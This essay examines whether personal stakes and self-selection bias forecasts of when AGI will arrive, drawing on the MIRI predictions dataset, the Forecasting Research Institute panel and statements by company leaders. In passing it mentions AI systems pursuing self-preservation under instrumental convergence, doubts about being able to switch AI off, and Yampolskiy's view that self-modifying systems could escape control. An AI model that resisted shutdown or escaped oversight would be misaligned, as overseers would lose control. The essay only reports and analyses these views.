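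AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, used a different method. It removed duplicates, survey results and entries that were not really about general AI, added a few predictions missed by the search, and ended up with 65. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted number of years until AI as −0.017, which is practically zero. If everyone had followed the strong reading exactly, with the same life expectancy, the correlation would have been −1, because each extra year of age would have brought the predicted date one year closer.

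### How the test could have missed a real effect

These results make it unlikely that most people who publish AI forecasts choose a date just before their own death. They are weaker evidence that the hope of survival has no effect at all, partly because the people in the dataset chose to make their views public. As one reader of *AI timeline predictions* commented, someone who thinks AI is near is more likely to consider the subject worth discussing in public.

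This kind of self-selection could hide the law even if it were true. Suppose that only people who expect AI within 30 years publish a forecast. A 30-year-old who expects AI in 50 years, just before her death, would not publish one. The only 30-year-olds in the dataset would be those with unusually short timelines, who may give similar answers to 60-year-olds. The relation between age and timeline would therefore be much weaker among published forecasts than in the whole population.

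AI Impacts checked for self-selection by comparing published predictions with surveys of similar people, who had not volunteered their views. About half of the surveys gave roughly the same dates as the predictions, and the rest gave later ones. AI Impacts estimated the difference at about a decade, but the groups were small and only roughly matched.

The 65 predictions also come from a few small circles. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI forecasting for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced five to the earliest AI scientists, 18 to a close group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 to interviews that one person, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Friends who have discussed AI for years may predict similar dates whatever their ages. The people who compiled the predictions had ties to the same futurists, so they may have missed forecasts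 made elsewhere.

Even a random sample of 65 would be too small to rule out a modest effect. A measured correlation of −0.017 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.26 and 0.23. Turning vague statements into exact years also adds random error, which tends to push the measured correlation towards zero.

A more basic difficulty is that the dataset doesn't record what the predictors wanted. Kelly's law is about "favorable" predictions, and some people in the dataset may have dreaded AI or not cared about it. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that human-level AI would not directly save anyone from death, whereas copying a mind into a computer might. Maes studied predictions of copying and Kelly studied predictions of the singularity, so the law might hold for those events and fail for human-level AI.

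AI Impacts nevertheless regards the result as evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly determine AI forecasts. That seems fair for the wish to survive, but it doesn't extend to the wish to keep a job or avoid a catastrophe, because neither would make a forecast depend on life expectancy. The group also suggests testing whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner. As with the 1932 election figures, though, such a correlation would not show whether the hope or the expectation came first.

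### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another old joke about AI, that it is always about 20 years away. Of the 62 predictions they labelled as expert, 21 (34 percent) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39 percent). The usual explanation is again self-interest. A 20-year forecast makes a researcher's work sound important now, and the researcher will probably have retired before anyone can show that the forecast was wrong.

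A motive like this would tie the predicted date to when the forecaster spoke, whereas the wish to survive would tie it to when she was born. Forecasters aged 30 and 60 would both say AI was 20 years away, and would say so again a decade later.

But a forecaster with no motive could also keep predicting that AI is the same number of years away. If she thinks AI has a constant 3 percent chance of arriving in any given year, her median forecast, the point at which the chance that AI has arrived passes one half, is 23 years away. If AI has not arrived ten years later and she still believes in the 3 percent, her median will again be 23 years away. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the general point that some reasonable beliefs look the same after time has passed, and considers the evidence for the self-serving explanation weak.

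### The error in the 2012 paper

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted conclusion, that experts predict AI no differently from anybody else, rested on a misread spreadsheet, as Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The public data had a column for how each person had arrived at a prediction, but none for expertise. One possible entry in that column was "expert authority", which apparently meant that the prediction relied on an expert's judgement without further reasons. The expert could be the predictor or someone a layperson had chosen to believe.

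Exactly 62 predictions had this entry, the same as the number of "experts" in the paper. An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date was therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who repeated a researcher's opinion could count as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the mistake.

The correction removes the support for their claim about experts, including the comparison between 34 and 39 percent. It also affects *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), which repeated the claim. The test of the Maes-Garreau law is unaffected because it did not use the column. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictors by their actual fields, 36 percent of all predictions were still 10 to 25 years ahead, although the share differed widely between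 AI researchers, futurists and others.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like the whole collection, and inferred that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes as earlier ones. AI Impacts pointed out that failed predictions are bound to have shorter timelines than average. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2005, three of the nine predictions have failed, two of them for 10 years and one for 20. The failed predictions are shorter on average than the full set, even though forecasters' habits never changed. If failed predictions do resemble the full set, this suggests that forecasters' habits have changed. But when AI Impacts compared predictions from before and after 2000, it found them fairly similar.

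### The promises of the 1950s and 1960s

The idea that AI forecasters are habitually too optimistic comes in large part from predictions by the field's founders. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics admired. The chess prediction was wrong by three decades. He also said that machines would, in the "visible future", handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but he gave no date. Marvin Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". His wording almost exactly matches the weak reading of Kelly's law, but he was 33 and could expect to live nearly another half century, so the phrase is little evidence that he fitted the date to his lifetime.

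In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine able to take over scientific research and design its own successors would exist by 1978. By 1970, he had moved the date for a machine that far surpassed any human intellect to around 1994, give or take ten years. His estimate should have stayed roughly the same if he had tied it to his own death, or moved by eight years if he had always put AI the same distance away. The 16-year shift looks more like the result of finding the problem harder than he had thought.

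Muehlhauser tracked down many of these quotations and found that some of the most famous are misleading. In 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. But in the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving and services that involve dealing with people face to face. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article is unreliable in other ways. For example, it calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

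Researchers who answered a survey were more cautious than the founders. In 1973, Donald Michie published a survey that asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. By contrast, all six public predictions from before 1980 in the cleaned dataset put AI less than 30 years away.

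AI Impacts takes the median in Michie's survey to be 50 years, longer than the median in most of the ten surveys it found from 2005 onwards. The figure is imprecise because respondents apparently could not choose anything between 20 and 50 years. Early hopes were also already fading by the time of the survey, so the same people might have given earlier dates in 1960.

Muehlhauser concluded that enthusiasm for human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards treated it as a medium-term prospect. AI boomed again in the early 1980s, but mainly because companies were buying "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. The collection that MIRI commissioned contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Even in the early years, the vast majority of publications gave no timetable, so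 sceptics may have written less about the future. The record shows that some prominent founders were much too optimistic for about 15 years, but not that the field as a whole was, or that it stayed so.

### Why the early forecasts were wrong

A forecast can be wrong by decades without motivated reasoning. Armstrong and colleagues examined the proposal for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. Its organisers, who included Minsky and the mathematician Claude Shannon, thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstract concepts. They had often made progress on difficult problems by building a simple model and improving it. Computers could already do calculations that had required highly skilled people, and nobody yet had good reason to think that understanding an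 English sentence would be much harder. Armstrong and colleagues judge that the proposal should have admitted more uncertainty, but that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. Even an impartial observer might well have made the same mistake.

But some well-informed people were more skeptical. Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that computers would eventually read handwriting faster than people do. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked, "Will I live so long?" Muehlhauser thinks that if he had studied the question for more than 40 hours at the time, he would probably have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce than with Simon and Minsky, especially after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed critique of the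 field.

If Muehlhauser is right, the evidence did not compel anybody to be optimistic, which makes a motive more plausible. But he was judging with hindsight, and he admits that he cannot know how convincing he would have found the arguments at the time. Simon and Minsky built their careers on AI, but they may have chosen the field because they already expected quick success, which would also explain the contrast between the two camps. No known forecast by either man predates his interest in the subject.

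There is some direct testimony that AI researchers exaggerated because they needed funding, which is a different motive from wanting to live long enough to see AI. In 1982, the AI researcher Patrick Winston told *Fortune* that in the days when funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". If the researchers knew they were exaggerating, their promises were strategic, and they might have given later dates in private. The cautious answers in Michie's survey would fit that account, but they would also fit a field in which only the optimists spoke up.

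## Do jobs, money and self-selection shape today's forecasts?

Winston said that AI researchers exaggerated when funding was scarce. Funding is now plentiful, but forecasters still have employers, investors and donors who care when AGI is predicted to arrive. An employee of an AI company might give an early date because of her job, or she might have taken the job because she already expected AGI soon. The second explanation is a selection effect and would not require her to reason badly.

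### Who becomes an expert on AI

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that self-selection makes experts tend to give earlier dates than equally well-informed people chosen at random. A person's timeline depends partly on what she knows about AI and partly on things that have little to do with it, such as general optimism. People inclined to expect fast progress are more likely to enter the field and, once there, more likely to specialise in AGI.

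Some invented numbers show how large the effect of self-selection could be. Suppose 900 students know the same facts about AI. A third of them think AGI is 20 years away, a third 40 and a third 60, so the average is 40. If 90 of the first group, 30 of the second and 15 of the third become AI researchers, the researchers' average is about 29 years, even though nobody has changed their mind. The 765 who chose other careers average about 42 years, which is much closer to the original average.

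In MIRI's collection of published predictions, AI Impacts found that the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher who worked on something else. AI researchers in turn gave earlier dates than people outside the field, though the groups in that comparison were small and hard to classify.

Expertise could explain the two-decade gap just as well. AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they have studied the problem more closely and know things other AI researchers don't. They may also be underestimating how long their own project will take, an error known as the planning fallacy. AI Impacts suggests treating the gap as a rough upper limit on the selection effect, because most of the other likely causes would also widen it. But if close study led AGI researchers to give later dates, expertise would narrow the gap, and the selection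 effect could be larger than the gap.

A skewed group distorts the overall picture only if it supplies a disproportionate share of the forecasts, as AI and AGI researchers do. They made 29 of the 41 statements since 2000 that AI Impacts counted, and 80 percent of the surveys it had recorded targeted them. AI Impacts concludes that published forecasts are probably too early by decades. Its evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because it cannot rule out expertise as the reason these researchers predict earlier dates.

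People also choose to work on AI for reasons unrelated to when they expect AGI to arrive. In a July 2026 essay, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Hassabis wrote that he had spent his life on AGI because of "a deep conviction" that it would be one of the most beneficial technologies ever invented. Someone with that conviction might work on AGI even if she thought it was 50 years away. The more people join for this reason, the less self-selection will skew the field's forecasts.

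### What forecasters gain from an early or a late date

Predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon helps an AI company raise money and hire engineers, who would rather join a project that is about to succeed. It also makes the company's views on regulation seem urgent. But it can frighten governments into stricter rules than the company wants, so a company that wanted to avoid regulation would do better to describe its systems as ordinary software. The prediction may also prove wrong while the same chief executive is still in charge.

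Groups that work on AI safety also have reasons to prefer an early date, since donors and journalists give more attention to a danger that is close. But these groups lose credibility if the date passes without a disaster. Academics who study other problems compete with work on AGI for grants and attention, so they gain if people think AGI is remote, while those who can present their work as preparation for AGI gain if people think it is near. Well-known sceptics would find it embarrassing to change their minds, and their audiences expect scepticism.

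Almost everyone in the debate therefore has some motive to give an early date and some motive to give a late one, so a critic who starts from the forecast can nearly always find a motive that fits it.

Some insiders state their interest openly. Jack Clark of Anthropic told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 to expect rapid change from AI. Introducing the speech in *Import AI 477* (2026), he described himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people causing it. An economist who knows this can see that he is not a neutral observer, but still can't tell from it how much to adjust his forecast.

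### What Hassabis said about his own forecast

In May 2026, Hassabis told Google's developer conference that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". In an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said he had used terms that were "a little bit provocative" partly because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare with more urgency.

Hassabis was talking about his choice of terms, not his date, so this was not an admission that his timeline was strategic. In the same interview, he said he still broadly expected AGI around 2030, with 2029 now a possibility, and attributed this to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. According to Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he and his colleagues had debated whether to use the phrase, and he had wanted to be "authentic"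 about what he thought. He may well have believed the phrase and also chosen it for its dramatic effect.

Hassabis's dates have become earlier, though more gradually than some critics suggest. In Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks*, published in December 2025, he put AGI five to ten years away and guessed that it would need one or two more major breakthroughs. He gave the same range at Davos in January 2026. A few months later, he told an audience at Stanford that it might arrive in 2030, plus or minus a year. The last two ranges overlap, since five years from January 2026 is early 2031, and he had already said in August 2025 that the date might fall at the lower end of his range. The AI sceptic Gary Marcus nonetheless presented the two statements as a contradiction in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* and sided with the more cautious one. The clearer change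 came in October 2026, when Hassabis moved to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

The remarks Marcus quotes include some evidence against a commercial motive. At Davos, an interviewer told Hassabis that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wished everyone could agree that AGI had already been achieved. Hassabis replied that AGI should not become "a marketing term". He defined it as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, including the ability to devise a new theory of physics as Einstein did, and he also required the physical skill of an elite athlete. An executive who wanted to claim AGI early would probably choose an easier test.

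Hassabis does have a policy to promote. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported in July that he wanted a new American body to screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. The case for such a body is stronger if AGI is near. But the rules would apply to Google too, so it is unclear whether the plan would help his company. Mowshowitz also suspected him of choosing his words strategically, but in the opposite direction, by being deliberately vague about how bad the risks might be.

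### A panel that compares people with different jobs

The interviews show how hard it is to infer a motive from one person's statements. With a survey, we can instead compare the forecasts of people with different jobs. The best source for this is the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. In its first three rounds, in 2025, Murphy and colleagues collected forecasts from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. They paid participants and offered prizes for accuracy under a scoring rule that rewards people for stating what they believe. These prizes give experts a reason to answer honestly, though a weak one for questions that nobody can settle for years.

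The team compared the four groups in pairs on 68 forecasts where it was clear which answer meant faster progress, making 408 comparisons. Only 32 of these (7.8 percent) were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is weak evidence of real differences, because many of the comparisons involved the same people answering related questions. Economists were not consistently more sceptical than the other groups, and people in the industry were not consistently more bullish.

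Murphy and colleagues caution that small differences are hard to detect in groups of this size, but the results are evidence against a large one. Experts as a whole expected faster progress than the general public, and a randomly chosen expert would give a faster forecast than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58 percent of the time, ignoring ties. If industry staff had differed that much from each of the other three groups, a rough calculation suggests that 60 to 85 of the 204 comparisons involving them would have been significant. Only 32 of all 408 comparisons were significant. A difference half as large could have gone undetected.

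Only 20 of the industry group's 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so most of the group came from outside the companies that lead the race. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18 percent of the people invited but 8 percent of those who took part in the first round. The team gave these employees' answers extra weight to compensate, but this helps only if those who replied think like those who did not. Employees with the most extreme views, or the most to hide, may have ignored the invitation.

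People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they will do the most good, were also over-represented, making up 14 percent of those invited and 28 percent of those who answered. The team defined these ties broadly, to include anyone whose work focused on AI safety. Reducing this group's weight to 12 percent made no meaningful difference to the overall results. If the group had held very different views about progress, the results should have changed. A moderate difference is still possible, because a median can stay almost the same when a minority loses weight.

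Earlier surveys show that who replies can affect the results. Murphy and colleagues note that the machine-learning researchers who replied to a 2018 survey had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than those who did not reply, and that researchers like them tended to give earlier dates. Murphy's team designed its panel partly to measure and correct for such differences.

### Why company leaders are ahead of the panel

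The heads of AI companies expected far more from AI than the median panellist did. In January 2025, Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things, and Altman said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term. When someone predicted that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, Elon Musk, who leads xAI, called the estimate "about right". The median panellist expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2 percent between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with the 6.8 percent that recent trends implied.

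The panel's industry group did not lean noticeably towards its leaders' views, which suggests that working in the industry is not enough to produce early dates. The leaders' larger stakes could explain why their dates were earlier, but so could their knowledge of unreleased systems. Self-selection could also explain it, since founding a company to build AGI takes more confidence than taking a job there. The leaders were also speaking in public, where a bold claim attracts attention, while the panellists were filling in a survey that rewarded accuracy.

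Murphy and colleagues originally measured the gap with a different question, which turned out to be flawed. They described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI would outcompete any human software engineer and independently develop new cures for cancer. In the first version of the report, they wrote that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance and the slow one 28 percent.

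Soon after the report appeared in November 2025, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum raised two objections in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*. One was that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots would make coffee and unload dishwashers in some homes. Metaculus did not expect such robots until mid-2032. Respondents could not choose anything slower, so the question might have led them to treat the slow scenario as a minimum.

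One of the report's authors replied that respondents had to choose the scenario that best matched their expectations, so anyone who expected less than the "slow" scenario would still choose it. Some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. The critic answered that the wording could still raise even sophisticated respondents' estimates. Only giving a second version of the question to a similar group could show whether it did.

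The other objection was more serious. The survey asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but the report presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. If an election forecaster is certain that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote in a two-way race, she thinks the candidate's chance of winning is 100 percent, not 55. Similarly, a panellist who was sure that progress would be moderate might still guess that 23 percent of her colleagues would call it rapid.

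The author who replied also defended this choice at first, but in December the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. The figure therefore doesn't show how likely the experts thought rapid progress was, so it can't measure how far they differ from company leaders. That gap still appears in the forecast for jobs and in the institute's 2026 survey, which asked directly about AGI and produced a conditional median of 2050. The comparison between professions is largely unaffected, since the scenarios were only one of the 14 questions it used.

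### Safety researchers and their colleagues

The panel found little difference between professions in their views on the speed of progress, but a smaller survey found a large difference in their views on danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10 percent of those emailed. It defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at science, technology, engineering and mathematics research. The experts rated statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

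| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

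Industry staff were the most likely to call the risks overstated, as one would expect if they were protecting their work. But they were only slightly more likely to do so than the academics, and the difference could easily be due to chance. They were also the least likely to say that safety work wastes time, although they might gain the most from saying so. And they were less confident than the safety researchers that current methods, which their industry sells, can produce AGI.

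The safety researchers' answers differ from the others' on most of these statements. Selection is an obvious explanation, because few people would devote their careers to a danger they thought was imaginary. Their jobs may also give them a reason to keep believing in it, or they may know the arguments better. Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts such as instrumental convergence. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, including self-preservation. He suggests that explaining these concepts would help the discussion. But people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it, so their unfamiliarity could be a result of their doubts as well as a cause.

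People's beliefs about AI also correlated with what they wanted from it. Those who thought humanity should build AGI soon rated the statement about turning AI off 3.4 on average, while those who thought humanity should never build AGI rated it 1.8. Wishful thinking would produce this pattern, since people who want AGI would like to believe that an off switch will work. But the belief may have come first, since trusting the switch is a good reason to want AGI sooner.

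The averages suggest that only seven safety researchers and 14 people from industry rated the statements, because every average for the first group is a multiple of 1/7 and every average for the second is a multiple of 1/14. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, to which Field belonged. The difference between them and the academics is probably too large to be due to chance, but it may reflect the views of that fellowship more than those of safety researchers in general.

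### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts about the next year or two can be checked to see in which direction people were wrong. In late 2025, the panel predicted the best score any AI would achieve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33 percent.

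The miss is less dramatic than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out below the article, the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the panel made its forecasts, the leading models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different problems. Luck also matters with so few problems. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about one time in six. The panel was forecasting the best score anyone achieved, which a single lucky result could raise permanently. A forecaster who overlooked this would give too low a figure even without a motive to do so.

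The institute had, however, already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and Todd's review of short-range forecasts suggested the same tendency. If selection or self-interest had made experts generally too optimistic about AI progress, they should have overestimated the scores. Either these pressures were weak or something stronger offset them, such as a habit of expecting progress to slow down. This reasoning may not apply to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. A programming score measures one skill under fixed rules, and experts might underestimate both how quickly AI masters tests and how much work remains between that and AGI.

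Some company leaders have erred in the opposite direction. In December 2024, Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. A year later, Hassabis said the industry was "definitely not there" on AGI, and in January he called existing systems "nowhere near" it. One panellist called Amodei's forecast that AI would do 90 percent of American coding within six months "a fantastic dud". Another complained that Musk had been making overoptimistic promises about self-driving cars for years.

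These misses are weak evidence of motive, even though they are what one would expect from people who gain by promising early results. Critics remember failed predictions better than unremarkable ones, so a list of failures is a poor guide to how often a person is wrong. Musk's forecast is also hard to score because he gave neither a probability nor a test. Even an unbiased forecaster is often wrong. If she gives a 30 percent chance to each of ten independent events, she should expect about three of them to happen, and someone who looked only at those three would think her probabilities were too low.

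To detect whether having a stake biases forecasts, researchers would need to compare people with different stakes on the same questions, or compare the same people's forecasts on questions where they have a stake and questions where they don't. For instance, employees of one AI company might overestimate its models' future test scores but predict a rival's correctly. The planning fallacy could also explain that pattern, but a general misjudgement of how fast AI is advancing could not. The institute plans to continue its panel for at least three years and to examine whether the people who predict the near future most accurately also make different long-range forecasts. If AGI specialists give early dates because they know more, they should do well on the short-range questions, whereas optimists who had merely selected themselves into the field would tend to predict too much progress.

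## When suspicion of bias should change a forecast

Anyone who has to act now on AI forecasts cannot wait years for such comparisons. A minister who hears the head of an AI company predict AGI by 2030 knows that he gains if people believe him. She has to decide how much to discount his forecast without knowing whether that incentive has affected it.

### From a motive to a discount

The argument "he gains from this claim, so discount it" depends on four premises:

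1. The forecaster gains if other people believe the forecast.
2. The gain makes him more likely to give this forecast even when it is wrong.
3. The listener is relying on his word, and not on reasons she can check for herself.
4. She has not already allowed for his interest.

If all four are true, she should give the forecast less weight than the same forecast from someone with nothing to gain.

Critics often show only that a forecaster benefits from a prediction, which is easy because almost everyone in the debate benefits from predicting some date. It is less certain that these benefits change what people predict. Card players' wishes affected their guesses much more than their probability estimates, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel found little difference between the forecasts of people in the AI industry and those of other experts.

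A motive also matters less when a forecaster publishes the evidence and reasoning behind a forecast. If a company publishes its models' test scores, outsiders can rerun the tests to check them, whatever the company's financial interest. That interest may well have influenced which tests the company published, so readers should look for missing results before dismissing the published ones.

When people learn that a source is biased, they can easily forget to check whether a forecast relies on that source or already corrects for its bias. If a minister took her estimate from a survey of academics, learning that company heads exaggerate gives her no reason to change it. If she has already added ten years to the company heads' date because of their shareholdings, a newspaper article about those shareholdings gives her no reason to add more.

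### What an interested opinion is worth

Some invented numbers show how large the discount should be. Suppose the minister gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 20 percent, then asks a neutral expert whether it will happen. This expert says "yes" 80 percent of the time if AGI really is coming by 2030, and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. Bayes' rule divides the chance of a correct "yes" by the chance of any "yes", correct or mistaken:

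(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

The neutral expert's "yes" therefore raises the minister's estimate from 20 to 50 percent. An expert who gains from an early date is more likely to say "yes," whether or not that is the correct answer.

| Expert | Says "yes" if AGI is coming | Says "yes" if it is not | Estimate after "yes" | Estimate after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
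| Interested | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Almost always says "yes" | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |

If an expert has an interest in answering "yes", his "yes" is much weaker evidence than a neutral expert's, but his "no" is stronger evidence because he is so reluctant to say it. Courts and historians pay special attention to statements that people make against their own interest for the same reason.

Even the expert who says "yes" regardless of the evidence does not push the estimate below 20 percent. His answer would lower it only if he said "yes" more often when AGI is not coming than when it is, and wanting an early date would not make him do that. It is a mistake to conclude that AGI must be far away because AI companies say it is close.

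Interested opinions can also add up. If three interested experts formed their views independently and all said "yes", the estimate would rise to 50 percent, the same as after one "yes" from the neutral expert. If two of them were only repeating the third, it would stay at 28 percent. If the minister thought there was only an even chance that an expert's stake affected his answer at all, his "yes" would raise her estimate to about 35 percent.

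A forecaster's bias makes a forecast less informative only when the size of the bias is unknown. If the minister knew that Nora, the researcher with shares and an illness, always added ten percentage points, the minister could subtract them from Nora's 40 percent and lose no information. In practice the minister has to guess the size of the bias, and if she dislikes a forecast, she can guess high. She would do better to choose a discount before she hears the forecast.

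It can also be hard to tell which statements go against a person's interest. Someone who predicts disaster often adds that she would love to be wrong, which makes her warning sound like a statement against her interest. A writer who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Violet Hour points out that she will be relieved if the disaster was reasonable to expect but didn't happen, whereas if her reasoning was bad from the start, she may have to accept that her projects were less worthwhile than she thought and that her community misjudged the problem. Violet Hour does not claim that pessimists reason worse than optimists, who have plenty of incentives of their own. But a pessimist's hope that the disaster won't happen doesn't entitle her forecast to the extra credibility of a statement against interest.

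### The charge that early timelines were a scam

In 2019, some critics called predictions of imminent AGI a scam. They argued that the field had come to reward these predictions because they attract money. One of their examples was the neuroscientist Henry Markram's 2009 prediction that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union later backed his Human Brain Project, which had a planned budget of more than a billion euros, but the project did not produce such a simulation.

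The critics also objected to how AI researchers treated sceptics. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the method behind most modern AI, deep learning, had told Gary Marcus to stop making a career of criticising deep learning without proposing practical alternatives. If critics must offer a better plan for building AGI, they can't argue that nobody knows how to build it. But LeCun was also telling the public that truly intelligent machines were very far off, so he was hardly defending a forecast that they would arrive soon.

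Defenders of the field replied that a scam requires intent, and that the critics were accusing people of fraud with evidence only of ordinary unconscious bias. The critics answered that a pyramid scheme costs investors their money whether or not its organiser believes in it. The critics were right about what to believe, because the interested expert's "yes" raises the minister's estimate to 28 percent whether the expert is lying or has fooled himself. The distinction still matters for assigning blame and for finding the truth, since a liar has a more honest forecast that somebody might uncover.

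A more damaging reply was that the critics had left out the incentives to give late dates. Many researchers remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, and feared another. Saying AGI was remote also sounded more scientific. A researcher could even get most of the benefits of hype at little risk by saying that AGI was distant but existing AI would transform industry.

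The critics responded, correctly, that finding a pressure towards late dates does not remove the pressure towards early ones, which still deserves consideration. But the claim that the field as a whole leans towards early dates requires weighing both pressures, and the critics had argued only for the early one.

Opponents also said that someone could write an equally persuasive account of the motives behind long timelines, or behind support for either American political party. If a search for motives always finds one, its result should not change anyone's mind. One participant suggested asking AI researchers which opinions they would be uncomfortable stating. If far more of them were afraid to call AGI distant than to call it near, that would be evidence that the overall pressure favors short timelines.

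The accusation of bias was stronger against people who kept their reasons secret. Some who expected AGI soon would not fully explain why, because they feared that the explanation would help somebody build it sooner. Outsiders could then only take their word for it. One proposed compromise was for forecasters to publish their probabilities and say roughly how much each depended on reasons they would not share. The same problem arose again in 2026, when Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's report.

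AI then advanced faster than most people expected. Six years after the dispute, one participant who had worried about hype conceded that AI's promoters had been right to call it underrated, whatever their incentives. Someone who had rejected their claims because of the promoters' motives would have been badly prepared for that progress. The episode doesn't show that the incentives had no effect, or that anybody's date for AGI was right.

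### Who is in denial?

People make similar accusations in the dispute over whether to slow AI down. Some supporters of restraint argue that developers have powerful incentives not to think hard about the dangers, and that dangers are easy to ignore when they are diffuse, uncertain and perhaps distant. Opponents reply that people who want a pause have reasons to undervalue what AI could offer, and that with so much at stake either way, there is no reason to assume one side is much more prone to denial.

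Developers have far more money at stake than campaigners, but a campaigner may care as much about her reputation as an executive does about shares, so comparing the sums does not show who is more biased. Selection may explain much of the difference in their views without anyone being in denial about the risks, because the people who push hardest for speed were probably the least worried to begin with.

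Guests on the Lex Fridman interview podcast have also questioned each other's motives. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests said about the risks of AI between 2018 and 2026. On whether AI might destroy humanity, six guests blamed complacency or denial for delays to safety work, an argument that included "motivated cognition" among researchers who find the risks unsettling. On the other side, one guest attributed the fear of AI to status anxiety among men who were used to being the smartest people around. Another argument, which the paper attributes to four guests, included the claim that people can use fear of doom to control regulation.

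But only a handful of the 70 lines of argument that Koçak and colleagues catalogued in this debate concerned motives. When the team paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, about 40 percent of the underlying disagreements were about causes, 26 percent about forecasts, 19 percent about facts and 11 percent about values. LeCun, for example, expects AI to improve gradually enough for developers to add safeguards as they go, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and escape any permanent control.

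Motives may still influence which of these accounts a guest finds convincing, and Koçak and colleagues do not try to explain why people argue as they do. But even proof that both men were biased would not show whether AI will improve gradually.

### Looking for signs of a motive

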